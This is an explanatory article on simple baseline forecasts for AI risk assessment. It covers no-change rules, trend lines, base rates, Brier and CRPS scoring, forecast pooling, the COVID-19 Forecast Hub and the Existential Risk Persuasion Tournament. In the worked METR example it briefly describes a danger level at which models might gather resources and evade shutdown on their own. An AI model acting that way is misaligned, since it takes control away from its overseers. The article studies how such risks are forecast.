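# Simple baseline forecasts in AI risk assessment: trend lines, base rates and no-change forecasts

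## Simple baseline forecasts and their use in risk assessment

AI risk assessment is the practice of judging, before harm occurs, what an AI system could do and which safeguards it needs. Much of it relies on forecasts. Security measures take time to build, so companies and governments want to know in advance when models will reach a dangerous level of ability, or how many incidents are likely in the next year. Most of these forecasts come from groups such as surveyed researchers, expert panels and users of forecasting websites, and their track record is short. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the American research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found that the field lacks the resolved forecasts needed to check how reliable its probabilities are.

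A baseline forecast follows from a fixed simple rule, with no judgment about the particular question. The rule may be to repeat the latest value, extend a line through past values, or take the share of comparable past cases in which an event happened. Such rules take almost no effort to apply, and anyone can repeat the calculation. Whether a baseline is more accurate than the experts is easily confused with whether adding it to their combined forecast improves that forecast. Adding it can help even if the baseline alone is less accurate than the experts.

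### A worked question

METR, a nonprofit research institute, measures AI systems by their time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. In November 2025 it estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model from OpenAI, had a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes. METR wanted to know whether OpenAI's models might soon speed up AI research more than tenfold, or gather resources and evade shutdown on their own. It judged that a model with a horizon below 20 hours would not be capable enough to do either. Twenty hours is therefore a usable danger level, although exceeding it would only remove METR's reassurance and would not mean that catastrophe was likely. The question for a forecaster in November 2025 is whether any model will have a horizon above 20 hours within a year.

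The no-change forecast is that the longest horizon stays at 2 hours 42 minutes, so the answer is no.

A trend-line forecast depends on the fitting window, the stretch of past data used to fit the line. METR's data supported a doubling time of seven months over the long run and four months in the more recent past. From the same starting point, twelve months of growth at the slower pace leads to about 8 hours 50 minutes, well short of the danger level, while the faster pace leads to about 21 hours 35 minutes, above it.

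A forecaster needs a reference class, a set of past cases to treat as comparable, to calculate a base rate. Going from 2 hours 42 minutes to 20 hours requires growth by a factor of 7.4, so one natural class is the past years in METR's series, and the forecaster would count how many of them had growth that fast.

| Year to the end of March | Longest horizon, start to end | Growth factor | 2 h 42 min after the same growth |
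|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2 s to 2 s | 1.0 | 2.7 h |
| 2021 | 2 s to 9 s | 4.5 | 12 h |
| 2022 | 9 s to 36 s | 4.0 | 11 h |
| 2023 | 36 s to 5 min | 8.3 | 22 h |
| 2024 | 5 min to 9 min | 1.8 | 5 h |
| 2025 | 9 min to about 1 h | 6.7 | 18 h |

One year in six qualifies, the one that ended with the release of GPT-4, so the base rate is about 17%. The last year in the table only just misses, and a slightly lower danger level would have doubled the figure. A different reference class changes it too. OpenAI, in its own safety report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, treated the model as having reached its "High" danger level in biology but not in cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. Counting danger levels instead of years gives one in three. (That is the share of levels ever reached, with no allowance for how long each had been in place, so it is a poor guide to a single year.)

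So the no-change rule gives a no, the trend line gives a no or a yes, and the base rate gives 17% or 33%. All three methods are simple, but each still involves choices. Forecasters use their judgment to choose a window or class instead of answering the question directly, which at least makes that judgment easier for other people to see and dispute.

A trend line can be extended past a time horizon of 20 hours, but the test needed to confirm that forecast may not work at that length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page it updates as it tests new models, has carried a warning since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) also describes the relevant abilities as getting harder to measure.

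### The formulas

Write $y_T$ for the latest value in a series and $\hat{y}_{T+h}$ for the forecast $h$ periods later. The no-change forecast is

$$\hat{y}_{T+h} = y_T .$$

For an event that has not happened, the no-change forecast is that it will not happen, a probability of zero. Statisticians connect this forecast with the random walk, in which each new value is the last one plus a random step. *Simple forecasting models*, a set of teaching notes from Duke University, derives the forecast for series whose past gives no information about the direction of the next move. If the steps do not average zero, the walk has "drift", and the forecast should move by that average each period.

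Trend extrapolation fits a line to past values and extends it. The plainest version is a straight line,

$$\hat{y}_{T+h} = a + b\,(T+h),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the values that make the squared gaps between the line and the past data as small as possible. A cruder alternative, the drift method, starts at the latest observation and uses the average change over the whole history as its slope, $(y_T - y_1)/(T-1)$. As the formula in *Introduction to Forecasting*, an online course text, makes plain, only the first and last observations matter to that slope, so one odd value at either end can spoil it. A fitted line uses every point, but it may pass well above or below the latest one.

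*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) makes a straight-line forecast of AI capability. The paper places models on a common capability scale, finds that the best have gained about 0.55 units a year, and multiplies by three to forecast a further gain of 1.65 units by October 2028. It calls this forecast naive and notes that it could fail if AI systems begin to speed up AI research, which would change the slope.

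Quantities that grow by a constant percentage need an exponential. With $d$ for the doubling time,

$$\hat{y}_{T+h} = y_T \cdot 2^{h/d}.$$

This exponential curve becomes a straight line on a logarithmic vertical axis, which is how forecasters usually fit it. A doubling time of seven months means growth by a factor of 3.3 a year, and one of four months means a factor of 8, which is why a modest disagreement about $d$ produced such different answers above. METR prefers the exponential for time horizons because it fitted the data from 2019 to early 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. METR also rejects the logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that levels off at a ceiling, because growth has shown no sign of slowing and, without data from the slowdown, tiny differences in the data lead to very different estimates of the ceiling.

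A score with a known ceiling is another matter. Suppose the best result on a test with a maximum of 100% rises from 44% to 86% in three years. Three more years of the same straight line lead to 128%, and the exponential does worse, at 168%. The standard remedy is to fit the line to the log-odds of the score instead. For a score $p$ between 0 and 1 this is

$$\operatorname{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p},$$

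the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures. In the example the log-odds go from −0.24 to 1.82. Another step of the same size reaches 3.87, which converts back to a score of 98%.

On the log-odds scale, a rise in success rate from 2% to 4% is nearly as large as a rise from 10% to 20%. The first takes a model from 1 success per 49 failures to 1 per 24, which multiplies the odds by 2.04. The second takes it from 1 per 9 to 1 per 4, which multiplies the odds by 2.25. In log-odds, the steps are 0.71 and 0.81. For a risk assessor this matters most at the bottom of the range, because hardly anyone looking at an ordinary chart would notice a model going from 2% to 4% on a hazardous task, while the later rise from 10% to 20% would be far more visible. Near the ceiling, a move from 96% to 98% is as large as one from 2% to 4%.

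The base rate is $k/n$, where $n$ is the number of cases in the reference class and $k$ is the number of those cases in which the event happened. When $k$ is zero, the base rate is the same as the no-change forecast, and statisticians have separate rules for that situation.

### Where the spread comes from

A single number is of little use for a question about risk, because the danger usually lies in the unlikely part of the range. A baseline therefore needs a spread around it, and the simplest source is the record of past changes. The last column of the table above applies each year's growth to the 2 hours 42 minutes of November 2025. The six results run from under 3 hours to about 22, with a median between 11 and 12 hours. One of the six is above 20 hours, which is the same information as the 17% base rate. Six values are too few to show what a one-in-fifty year would look like.

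With a longer record, forecasters often summarise past changes by their standard deviation $\sigma$. For a no-change forecast, if the changes are independent and roughly bell-shaped, about 95% of outcomes should fall within

$$y_T \pm 1.96\,\sigma\sqrt{h}.$$

Suppose a database recorded 50 incidents last year and past yearly changes had a standard deviation of 8. The range for next year is 50 ± 16. Four years ahead it is 50 ± 31, about twice as wide, because the range widens with the square root of the number of years.

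METR built the spread for its own assessment with a bootstrap, a method that repeatedly resamples the existing data at random. For each resampled set, it recalculated the growth rate of OpenAI's models and the current horizon, then extended the trend line, allowing for models that OpenAI might have had internally before release. It then took the 97.5th percentile of the results, which was 13 hours 25 minutes for April 2026. METR thought that most reasonable versions of the calculation would stay below 20 hours. It added that an algorithmic breakthrough or an unusually large increase in computing power could break the trend. The spread does not account for changes unlike any in the past data, because the bootstrap only resamples that data.

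Measurement error widens the range further. When METR (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks, it disclosed that it had measured human working times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were much less certain. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual human testers would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In the worked question, that factor alone would raise the slower trend line from 8 hours 50 minutes to just over 20 hours. Uncertainty about the horizons may therefore be a bigger problem for forecasters than uncertainty about the doubling time.

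### Scoring a forecast

The Brier score is the usual measure for yes-or-no questions. For a stated probability $p$ and an outcome $o$, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, the score on one question is

$$(p-o)^2,$$

and a forecaster's overall score is the average over all questions. Lower is better. Someone who gave the worked question 17% would score 0.03 if the answer turned out to be no and 0.69 if it turned out to be yes. Answering 50% to everything always earns 0.25. According to Metaculus, a forecasting website with thousands of users, random probabilities average 0.33, so a forecaster with no knowledge does better to admit it.

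If events of some kind happen one time in six, a forecaster who always says 17% will average a Brier score of 0.139, and one who always says zero will average 0.167, a clear difference. If they happen one time in a hundred, always saying 1% averages 0.0099 and always saying zero averages 0.0100. The two scores are almost the same, even though a safety team would treat a 1% chance of disaster very differently from no chance at all. I would therefore not give much weight to a no-change rule's good score on a set of rare events that mostly didn't happen.

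Brier scores also depend on how hard the questions are. A forecaster whose probabilities are exactly right still averages $p(1-p)$ on events that have probability $p$, which is 0.21 at 30% and 0.25 at 50%. A Brier score therefore means little without another forecast's score on the same questions to compare it with.

For quantities, such as a time horizon or a number of incidents, the counterpart is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. The forecaster supplies a whole distribution, written as $F(x)$, the probability that the result will be $x$ or less. If the result is $y$, the score is

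$$\int \big(F(x) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le x\}\big)^2\,dx,$$

where the second term is 1 when $y$ is at most $x$ and 0 otherwise. In effect it takes the Brier score of the question "will the result be $x$ or less?" and adds it up over every possible $x$. Suppose a forecaster gives even chances to 8 hours and 16 hours, and the result is 12. Between 8 and 16 the forecast probability is 0.5 and so is always 0.5 away from the truth. The score is 0.25 × 8, or 2 hours. A forecaster who had named 8 hours with certainty would score 4, since for a single number the CRPS is just the size of the miss.

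Both scores are proper, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe. Jordan, Krüger and Lerch (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts with scoringRules*, give the formal condition that if outcomes follow a distribution $G$, no other forecast has a lower expected score than $G$. Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, point out that rewarding honesty is different from ranking quality. The ordinary CRPS is in the units of the quantity being forecast, so a miss measured in minutes would count for much more than the same miss measured in hours. Nane and Cooke propose a version that does not depend on scale, and Metaculus rescales each question's range to run from 0 to 1.

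The skill score turns the comparison with a baseline into one number. Wheatcroft (2019), in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, describes it as the gain over another forecasting system, as a proportion of the gain from forecasting the outcome perfectly. Where a perfect score is zero, this is

$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{score of the forecast}}{\text{score of the baseline}}.$$

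A skill score of zero means the forecast did no better than the baseline, and a negative score means it did worse. On yes-or-no questions about AI, the median forecast of Metaculus users had a Brier score of 0.207, compared with 0.25 for a constant forecast of 50%, which gives a skill score of 17%. On questions about quantities, the continuous ranked probability score was 0.096, compared with 0.172 for a baseline that spread its probability evenly over the range, which gives a skill score of 44%. Both baselines are weak. If only 30% of a set of yes-or-no questions resolve yes, a constant forecast of 30% has a Brier score of 0.21, and a score of 0.207 would be only about 1% better.

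### Three uses of a baseline

The oldest use of a baseline forecast is as a standard for judging experts. To justify their cost, the experts have to score better than the baseline on the same questions, and they often do not. *Low-hanging fruit*, a chapter of an online forecasting textbook, cites Steve Morlidge's finding that half of the forecasts across several businesses were no more accurate than a no-change forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* applied both a no-change rule and a trend rule to a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity. It attributed the rules' good results partly to the mix of questions, many of which concerned unlikely events or quantities that change slowly. The experts must not see the baseline before they answer, because it could influence them.

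Experts can also start from a baseline and adjust it. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes one such case. In January 2026 the longest measured time horizon was about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra, an AI researcher, suspected that growth had sped up and raised the median forecast to 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of less than about 15 and a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. By early March METR had estimated the time horizon of a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours, and Cotra judged the forecast much too conservative. The adjustment seems to have been in the right direction but too small, though the measurement was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Starting from the trend kept the forecast tied to evidence, but probably also kept it close to the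 trend.

Structured expert elicitation is a fixed procedure for getting probabilities from experts. It has set rounds, feedback between rounds and a rule for combining the answers. An organiser who wants to use a baseline as a starting point would show it to the experts before the first round or as part of the feedback.

The last use is to include the baseline in a pooled forecast, a single forecast made by combining several. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) describes a pooled forecast that is the unweighted median of forecasts from four AI models. In September 2026, the pooled forecast was a 6% chance of an AI-caused global catastrophe by 2050, and the individual models' forecasts ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. Adding a no-change forecast of zero as a fifth member would lower the median to the second-lowest of the four models' forecasts, and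 would cut a simple mean by a fifth. Whether this makes the pooled forecast more accurate depends on how the baseline's errors relate to those of the other forecasts. If those forecasts already started from the same baseline, adding it mostly counts the same evidence twice.

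## When a simple forecast improves a group forecast

Averaging a forecast with a less accurate one can improve it, because their errors may partly cancel. If a panel's estimate of next year's incidents is 10 too high and a trend line's is 14 too low, the average is 2 too low. Over many questions, the benefit of averaging depends on how large the errors are and how strongly they are correlated.

### Averaging two forecasts

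Suppose neither forecast is biased, so that the errors of each average out to zero over many questions. Write $s_1$ for the standard deviation of the group's errors, $s_2$ for that of the baseline's, and $c$ for the correlation between them, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always move in step. The error of the equal-weight average is half the sum of the two errors, so its variance is

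$$\frac{s_1^2+s_2^2+2c\,s_1s_2}{4}.$$

The average beats the group when this is smaller than $s_1^2$. Dividing both sides by $s_1^2$ and writing $r$ for $s_2/s_1$ gives

$$r^2+2cr<3,$$

which holds as long as $r$ is below $\sqrt{c^2+3}-c$.

| Correlation of errors | Largest $r$ at which averaging helps | Fall in typical error if both are equally accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.73 | 29% |
| 0.5 | 1.30 | 13% |
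| 0.8 | 1.11 | 5% |
| 1 | 1.00 | none |

Taking an equal-weight average of a group forecast and a baseline whose errors are 1.5 times as large improves on the group forecast if the errors are uncorrelated, but does worse if their correlation is 0.5. In AI forecasting the correlation is probably high, because many forecasters have seen charts of the time horizons and benchmark scores that a trend line would use.

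### Choosing the weight

The two weights need not be equal. J. M. Bates and C. W. J. Granger worked out the best ones in 1969, using the variances and covariance of the errors, according to *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015). The baseline's share is

$$w^*=\frac{s_1^2-c\,s_1s_2}{s_1^2+s_2^2-2c\,s_1s_2},$$

and the group gets the rest. With $r=1.5$ and $c=0.5$, the baseline gets 14%. Combining at that weight lowers the typical error by about 2%, while equal weights raise it by 9%. Because the error variance is a parabola in the weight, any weight between zero and twice the best one is an improvement. In this example that means anything up to 29%, so an organiser who is unsure of the right weight is fairly safe with a small one. Once $r$ exceeds $1/c$, the formula gives a negative weight, and the best combination subtracts part of the baseline.

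In practice, equal weights often do as well as calculated ones. For a somewhat better baseline, with $r=1.2$ and $c=0.5$, the best weight is 32%, which lowers the group's typical error by 7%. Equal weights lower it by 5%. But an organiser has to estimate the best weight from past questions. With 20 resolved questions and independent, bell-shaped errors, the estimate will typically be off by about 20 percentage points, which is more than the 18-point gap between 32% and 50%. It takes about 25 questions for the estimated weight to do better on average than equal weights.

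Economists call this the "forecast combination puzzle". *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) credits Smith and Wallis with the explanation that a simple average can do better when the best weights are close to equal, because estimating those weights adds error. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of fifty years of research, cites work by Elliott showing that the benefit of the best weights over equal ones is often too small to make up for the estimation error. A study cited in *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) found "only a very modest case" for anything but equal weights.

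This is good evidence for weighting forecasts of similar quality equally, but much weaker evidence for giving half the weight to a crude baseline that is clearly worse than the group. The arithmetic above suggests a small weight for such a baseline.

### Errors on the same side

The reasoning so far assumes that the forecasts are unbiased. If two forecasts are both too low, their average is also too low, and less accurate than the higher of the two. By March 2026, Cotra's time-horizon forecast and the lower trend line it started from both looked too low, so averaging them would have made Cotra's forecast worse.

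Over many questions, a shared bias limits the benefit of averaging much as a high correlation between errors does. Averaging two equally accurate forecasts with unrelated random errors lowers the typical error by 29%. If both forecasts also have the same bias, twice the size of their typical random error, averaging lowers the typical error by only 5%. A no-change forecast is biased low for anything that mostly grows, so adding it helps a group that tends to expect too much growth and hurts a group that tends to expect too little.

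Adding a constant to a weighted combination of forecasts can remove a steady bias. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* describes a method by Granger and Ramanathan that estimates the weights and the constant from past forecasts and outcomes, without requiring the weights to add up to one. In their comparison of three approaches, this one had the smallest squared error. But the constant is one more number to estimate, and it helps only if the bias continues.

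On a yes-or-no question, two probabilities between 0 and 1 always miss on the same side. Averaging can still help over a set of questions, because the nearer forecast is not always the same one. Let $B_1$ and $B_2$ be the Brier scores of the group and the baseline, and let $D$ be the average squared difference between their probabilities. The Brier score of the equal-weight average is exactly

$$\frac{B_1+B_2}{2}-\frac{D}{4},$$

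so averaging improves on the group when $B_2-B_1<D/2$. If the group scores 0.15 and the baseline 0.17, averaging helps only if $D$ is above 0.04, which means that the two typically differ by more than 20 percentage points. This test needs no assumption about bias or correlation, and anyone with a set of resolved questions can apply it.

### One baseline among a hundred people

The median of 100 forecasts is the midpoint between the 50th and 51st in order of size. Adding a baseline lower than the 50th makes the 50th the new median, however low the baseline is. If those two forecasts are half a percentage point apart, the median falls by a quarter of a point. In a mean, the baseline has a weight of 1/101, so adding a baseline of zero lowers a mean of 20% to 19.8%.

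An organiser who wants the baseline to count must therefore set its weight deliberately. The simplest way is to pool the people's forecasts first and then combine the result with the baseline. If a baseline of zero gets 25% of the weight, a pooled forecast of 20% becomes 15%. The same problem arises in large pools of forecasting bots.

Pooling also raises the standard that a baseline has to meet, because a baseline that matches or beats the average expert may still be much less accurate than the mean of the experts' forecasts. Suppose 100 experts each have errors of typical size 1, and the correlation between any two experts' errors is 0.3. The errors of their mean have a typical size of about 0.55, so a baseline as accurate as one expert is 1.8 times as inaccurate as the group. Even if the baseline's errors are unrelated to the group's, averaging the two forecasts with equal weights would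 be less accurate than using the group forecast alone. The ideal weight on the baseline in that case is about 23%.

### Experts against extrapolation

The best-known comparison of experts with simple rules is in *Expert Political Judgment*, a 2005 book by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. The study ran for almost twenty years. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) gives its size as 284 experts and about 29,000 predictions. Collins explains in *Expert Political judgment*, an online chapter about the book, that experts typically divided ten points among three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election. Tetlock compared their answers with random guessing and with rules that predicted more of the same.

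Dan Gardner and Tetlock wrote in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011) that the average expert did slightly worse than the extrapolation rules. Tetlock called experts who applied one big idea everywhere "hedgehogs", and those who drew on many ideas and doubted their own conclusions "foxes". Foxes sometimes beat the extrapolation rules, though not by much, and hedgehogs clearly lost to them. LeCompte's review, *Expert Political Judgment*, describes hedgehogs as predicting too much change. A no-change rule predicts too little, so averaging the two might well have helped hedgehogs, but the contest only compared separate forecasts.

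Tetlock's study also compared the rules with individuals working alone, so it doesn't show how a pooled forecast would have done. Tetlock had promised the experts anonymity and offered no public prize for accuracy. The most accurate forecasts came from formal statistical models, which are much more complicated than repeating the past. According to Tetlock's figures, quoted in *Book Review* (2019), a blog post on his book, the models explained an average of 47% of the variation in outcomes, while the best people struggled to explain more than 20%.

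A smaller follow-up had a different result. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. They compared people with a no-change forecast of zero and with a base rate that could only be calculated in hindsight. Over 10 and 25 years, experts on proliferation beat both by wide margins. Their average Brier score was 0.034, compared with 0.057 for other forecasters. On border changes and secessions, experts and non-experts both beat the base rate, but the experts did no better than the non-experts. There were only 4 proliferation experts in the 1988 sample and 11 in the 1997 sample.

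Averaging the experts' proliferation forecasts with a base rate, at equal weights, would have made them less accurate. A constant forecast at the overall frequency of events would have scored about 0.078, which is 0.044 worse than the experts. Including it would have helped only if $D$, the average squared difference between the constant forecast and the experts' probabilities, had been above 0.088. The breakdown of the experts' score implies that $D$ was at most about 0.07. The experts were already well calibrated, meaning that events happened about as often as their probabilities implied, so moving those probabilities towards the base rate would mostly have discarded useful information.

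Averaging in a constant narrows the spread of pooled probabilities, but sometimes a group forecast needs the opposite adjustment. Tetlock's Good Judgment Project won a forecasting tournament that the US intelligence community sponsored from 2011 to 2013. One of its methods, called extremizing, moved pooled probabilities further from 50%. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues credited extremizing with a 35% improvement over unweighted averaging. Extremizing makes sense when forecasters know different things, because each hedges for information that only others have, which makes their average too cautious. If they disagree mostly because of random error, plain averaging is enough.

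### Simple and complex statistical methods

Spyros Makridakis and colleagues ran large competitions in which many statistical methods forecast the same time series. Green and Armstrong (2015), in *Simple versus complex forecasting*, calculated how the simple methods did in the first three competitions. These methods included exponential smoothing, which averages past values and gives recent ones more weight, and the no-change forecast after removing seasonal patterns.

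| Competition | Simple methods compared with | Average reduction in percentage error |
|---|---|---|
| First (1982), 1,001 series | 16 more complex methods | 34% |
| Second (1993), 23 monthly series | 5 expert forecasters and 2 statistical models | 27% |
| Third (2000), 3,003 series | 17 more complex methods | nearly 1% |

The second competition is the most relevant to expert judgment, because the five forecasters had information about causes that the simple methods lacked. By the third competition, the simple methods' advantage had nearly disappeared. Green and Armstrong attribute this to competitors learning from the earlier results and entering fewer of the complex methods that had failed badly. The figures do not cover the later competitions or the machine-learning methods developed since.

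The seasonal adjustment reduced the average error on 68 monthly series in the first competition from 23.0% to 17.7%. Even a simple baseline can need some care, because a poor one makes experts look better than they are.

Green and Armstrong also reviewed 32 papers with 97 comparisons. The simple method was more accurate, or about as accurate, in 81 of them. In the 25 papers with usable numbers, complex methods had 27% more error on average. But Green and Armstrong count a method as simple if the people using the forecast can understand it, however many variables it has, so averages of several forecasts and models that add up dozens of factors can qualify. The results support simple methods in general, and only some concern a no-change rule or a trend line. Green and Armstrong call their estimates crude and don't claim to have found every study. They also judged for themselves which methods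 were simple, though they published their ratings and asked other researchers for contrary evidence.

### The COVID-19 Forecast Hub

From April 2020 the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected weekly forecasts from dozens of research teams and combined them into a pooled forecast, or ensemble. It also published a no-change baseline, described in *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths* (Ray, Brooks and colleagues, 2022). The baseline's central forecast for each state was the latest weekly count. Its spread was based on all past weekly changes in that state, plus the same changes with their signs reversed. If deaths had once risen by 30 in a week, the spread allowed for both a rise and a fall of 30, which kept the centre at the latest value. Forecasts for later weeks repeated this step, and any result below zero became zero.

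*Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) compared 28 models over 79 weeks on their forecasts of deaths one to four weeks ahead. It measured each model's error relative to a baseline, using a score close to the continuous ranked probability score. Of the 26 models from outside the Hub, 17 beat the Hub's baseline, as did the Hub's own ensemble. The ensemble had 39% less error than the baseline, compared with 37% less for the best single model, and was the only model to beat the baseline in every location.

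Some teams scored worse than the baseline because they were overconfident. One model, Covid19Sim, made central forecasts with 15% less error than the baseline's, but the ranges that should have contained 95% of outcomes contained only 34%, compared with 88% for the baseline. Covid19Sim's overall score was 2% worse than the baseline's.

The ensemble included every model that submitted a complete set of forecasts for deaths. The baseline seems to have met that condition, but Cramer and colleagues do not explicitly say whether it was included. Including it would have made little difference, because the ensemble was a median from July 2020 and about 41 models were submitting forecasts each week by 2021. One of the outside models was a random walk, so the pool probably already contained something close to a no-change forecast. The Hub's results are strong evidence that a pool can beat a no-change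 rule, but they do not show whether adding the rule improves the pool, which would require scoring the ensemble with and without it.

The ensemble's weak point was that its models shared a bias, generally forecasting too few deaths when deaths were rising and too many when they were falling. In some waves, the ensemble's 95% ranges contained the result less than 80% of the time. A no-change forecast errs in the same directions as the models, so giving it more weight would have made the central forecast worse when deaths were rising and public health officials most needed a warning.

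### Conditions that favoured simple methods

Simple rules did best where forecasters knew little about the direction of the next change. Green and Armstrong give the example of share prices one day ahead, for which researchers have been unable to beat a no-change forecast. In the Hub's data, 11 models beat the baseline one week ahead and 19 beat it four weeks ahead, probably because an epidemic's direction matters more over a month than over a week. But a longer horizon doesn't always give people an advantage. In a 2015 master class published by Edge, Tetlock said that on political questions five years ahead, even people who beat random guessing did no better than simple extrapolation. To beat a simple rule, people need useful knowledge that the rule leaves out, as the proliferation experts had over 25 years.

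A no-change rule also does well when outcomes change slowly, as in the 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, and does worse when they change abruptly. In *Judging Judgment*, Bueno de Mesquita (2010) argues that statistical forecasts do poorly when old patterns break down, especially when decision-makers face high stakes. This is a serious limit for risk assessment, though more elaborate methods can also miss turning points, as the COVID-19 models did.

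Simple ways of combining forecasts did best when teams had short track records or their rankings were unstable. Some of the Hub's teams went from among the best to among the worst within a few weeks, so past accuracy was a poor basis for weighting their forecasts. Ray and colleagues recommended an equally weighted median in such conditions, partly because a median limits the effect of a faulty submission. They found that weights based on past accuracy could help when some teams had performed consistently well, and in November 2021 the Hub adopted such weights for its forecasts of deaths.

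Few forecasting questions about AI progress have been resolved, and expert forecasts probably share some errors with any trend line. A small fixed weight on the baseline, chosen before the results are known, is therefore easier to defend than an equal weight or one estimated from the few past questions.

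## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 2022 to 2025

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) is probably the most direct comparison of simple rules with a group that discussed risk questions at length. Unlike the experts in Tetlock's study, its participants argued about their forecasts for four months. The organisers later compared individuals, the group's median and two simple rules on the same questions.

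### Design

*Improving judgments of existential risk*, a research proposal, makes the case for such a tournament. It argues that debates about distant dangers tend to stall because nobody has a reliable way to weigh the competing claims. It proposes that forecasters still be held to account for their short-term accuracy while researchers try new ways to advance the long-term debate. The XPT therefore needed questions about both the near and the distant future. Tetlock's team recruited people through *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, which listed horizons of under 3 years, 10 years, and 30 years or more, with AI, biosecurity, climate and nuclear war as the main subjects.

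The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October 2022. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023), the 169 participants were 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, who were selected for top accuracy in past forecasting tournaments. They forecast over four stages, alone at first and then in teams. The organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive explanations because they wanted to know whether people with opposing views could change each other's minds.

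Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that the experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about long-run threats from AI, and that neither group changed the other's forecasts much. This was disappointing for the tournament's aim of persuasion, but it may have been good for the median forecast, because pooling would have added almost nothing if months of discussion had brought everyone to the same forecast.

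The participants answered 172 questions, 38 of which had resolved by mid-2025. These covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture, AI benchmarks and other signs of AI progress. They were the tournament's short-term questions, so the accuracy results cover forecasts up to about three years ahead.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on the 38 questions when the institute counted only experts answering within their own field. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations and was not statistically significant. If scores follow a bell curve, a gap of that size is the distance from the 50th percentile to the 57th.

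A sample of educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or around the 3rd percentile, which suggests that some kind of skill or knowledge helped.

The Forecasting Research Institute found that individual participants did not forecast more accurately than either a no-change rule or a rule that extended the current trend. The median of the participants' forecasts was roughly one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, which on a bell curve would move a typical forecaster to about the 84th percentile. The institute found weak evidence that the median was better than the no-change rule and no evidence that it was better than the trend rule.

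These results place the no-change rule between a typical participant and the median. The trend rule's position is less certain, since the lack of evidence that the median beat it could mean that the median tied, lost narrowly or had a small win hidden by chance. Thirty-eight questions are too few to separate forecasts of similar quality. Even if the questions were independent, one forecast's average advantage over another would have to be about 0.32 times the standard deviation of that advantage across questions to reach the usual level of statistical significance. Several questions were about the same technology, so their results were related. If the 38 questions held only as much information as ten independent ones, the figure would be 0.62.

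### From a rule to a scorable forecast

The institute does not explain in its summary of the results how it turned each rule into a forecast it could score. The method could affect the comparison, because participants could spread their probability over many possible results, while the simplest no-change rule gives only one.

Suppose the best score on a benchmark, a standard test for AI systems, is 50%. A no-change forecast of exactly 50% has a continuous ranked probability score of 0 if the benchmark score stays there and 20 points if it rises to 70%. Spreading the forecast evenly between 40% and 60% makes the result slightly worse if nothing changes (1.7 points) and noticeably better if the benchmark score rises to 70% (16.7 points). The exact 50% forecast would be unusable under a logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability given to the actual result, because a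 single wrong forecast made with certainty earns an infinitely bad score.

The trend rule also depends on the fitting window and the scale used for the line. Some questions hardly suit either rule, such as the one that asked in which year an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. "No change" implies that this never happens, and there are no past wins from which to extend a trend. A forecaster could extend AI systems' scores on Olympiad problems instead, but would have to judge which problems and systems to include.

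### Too little progress in AI, too much in climate technology

Participants expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. The table shows the probability each group assigned to the actual outcome. MATH is a set of competition mathematics problems, MMLU tests knowledge across many academic subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long texts.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
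| MATH result | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU result | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY result | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold-medal performance, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on all four, though the Olympiad result would have surprised them too. Their 43.5% for QuALITY was hardly a miss. On *What will be the best non-human SAT-style score*, a Metaculus question by elifland (2022) about the hardest QuALITY questions, the crowd's forecast was too high, at 80.6 against a result of 69.7. That question may have had different rules from the tournament's, but it is a reason not to treat all four outcomes as equally strong evidence of underestimation.

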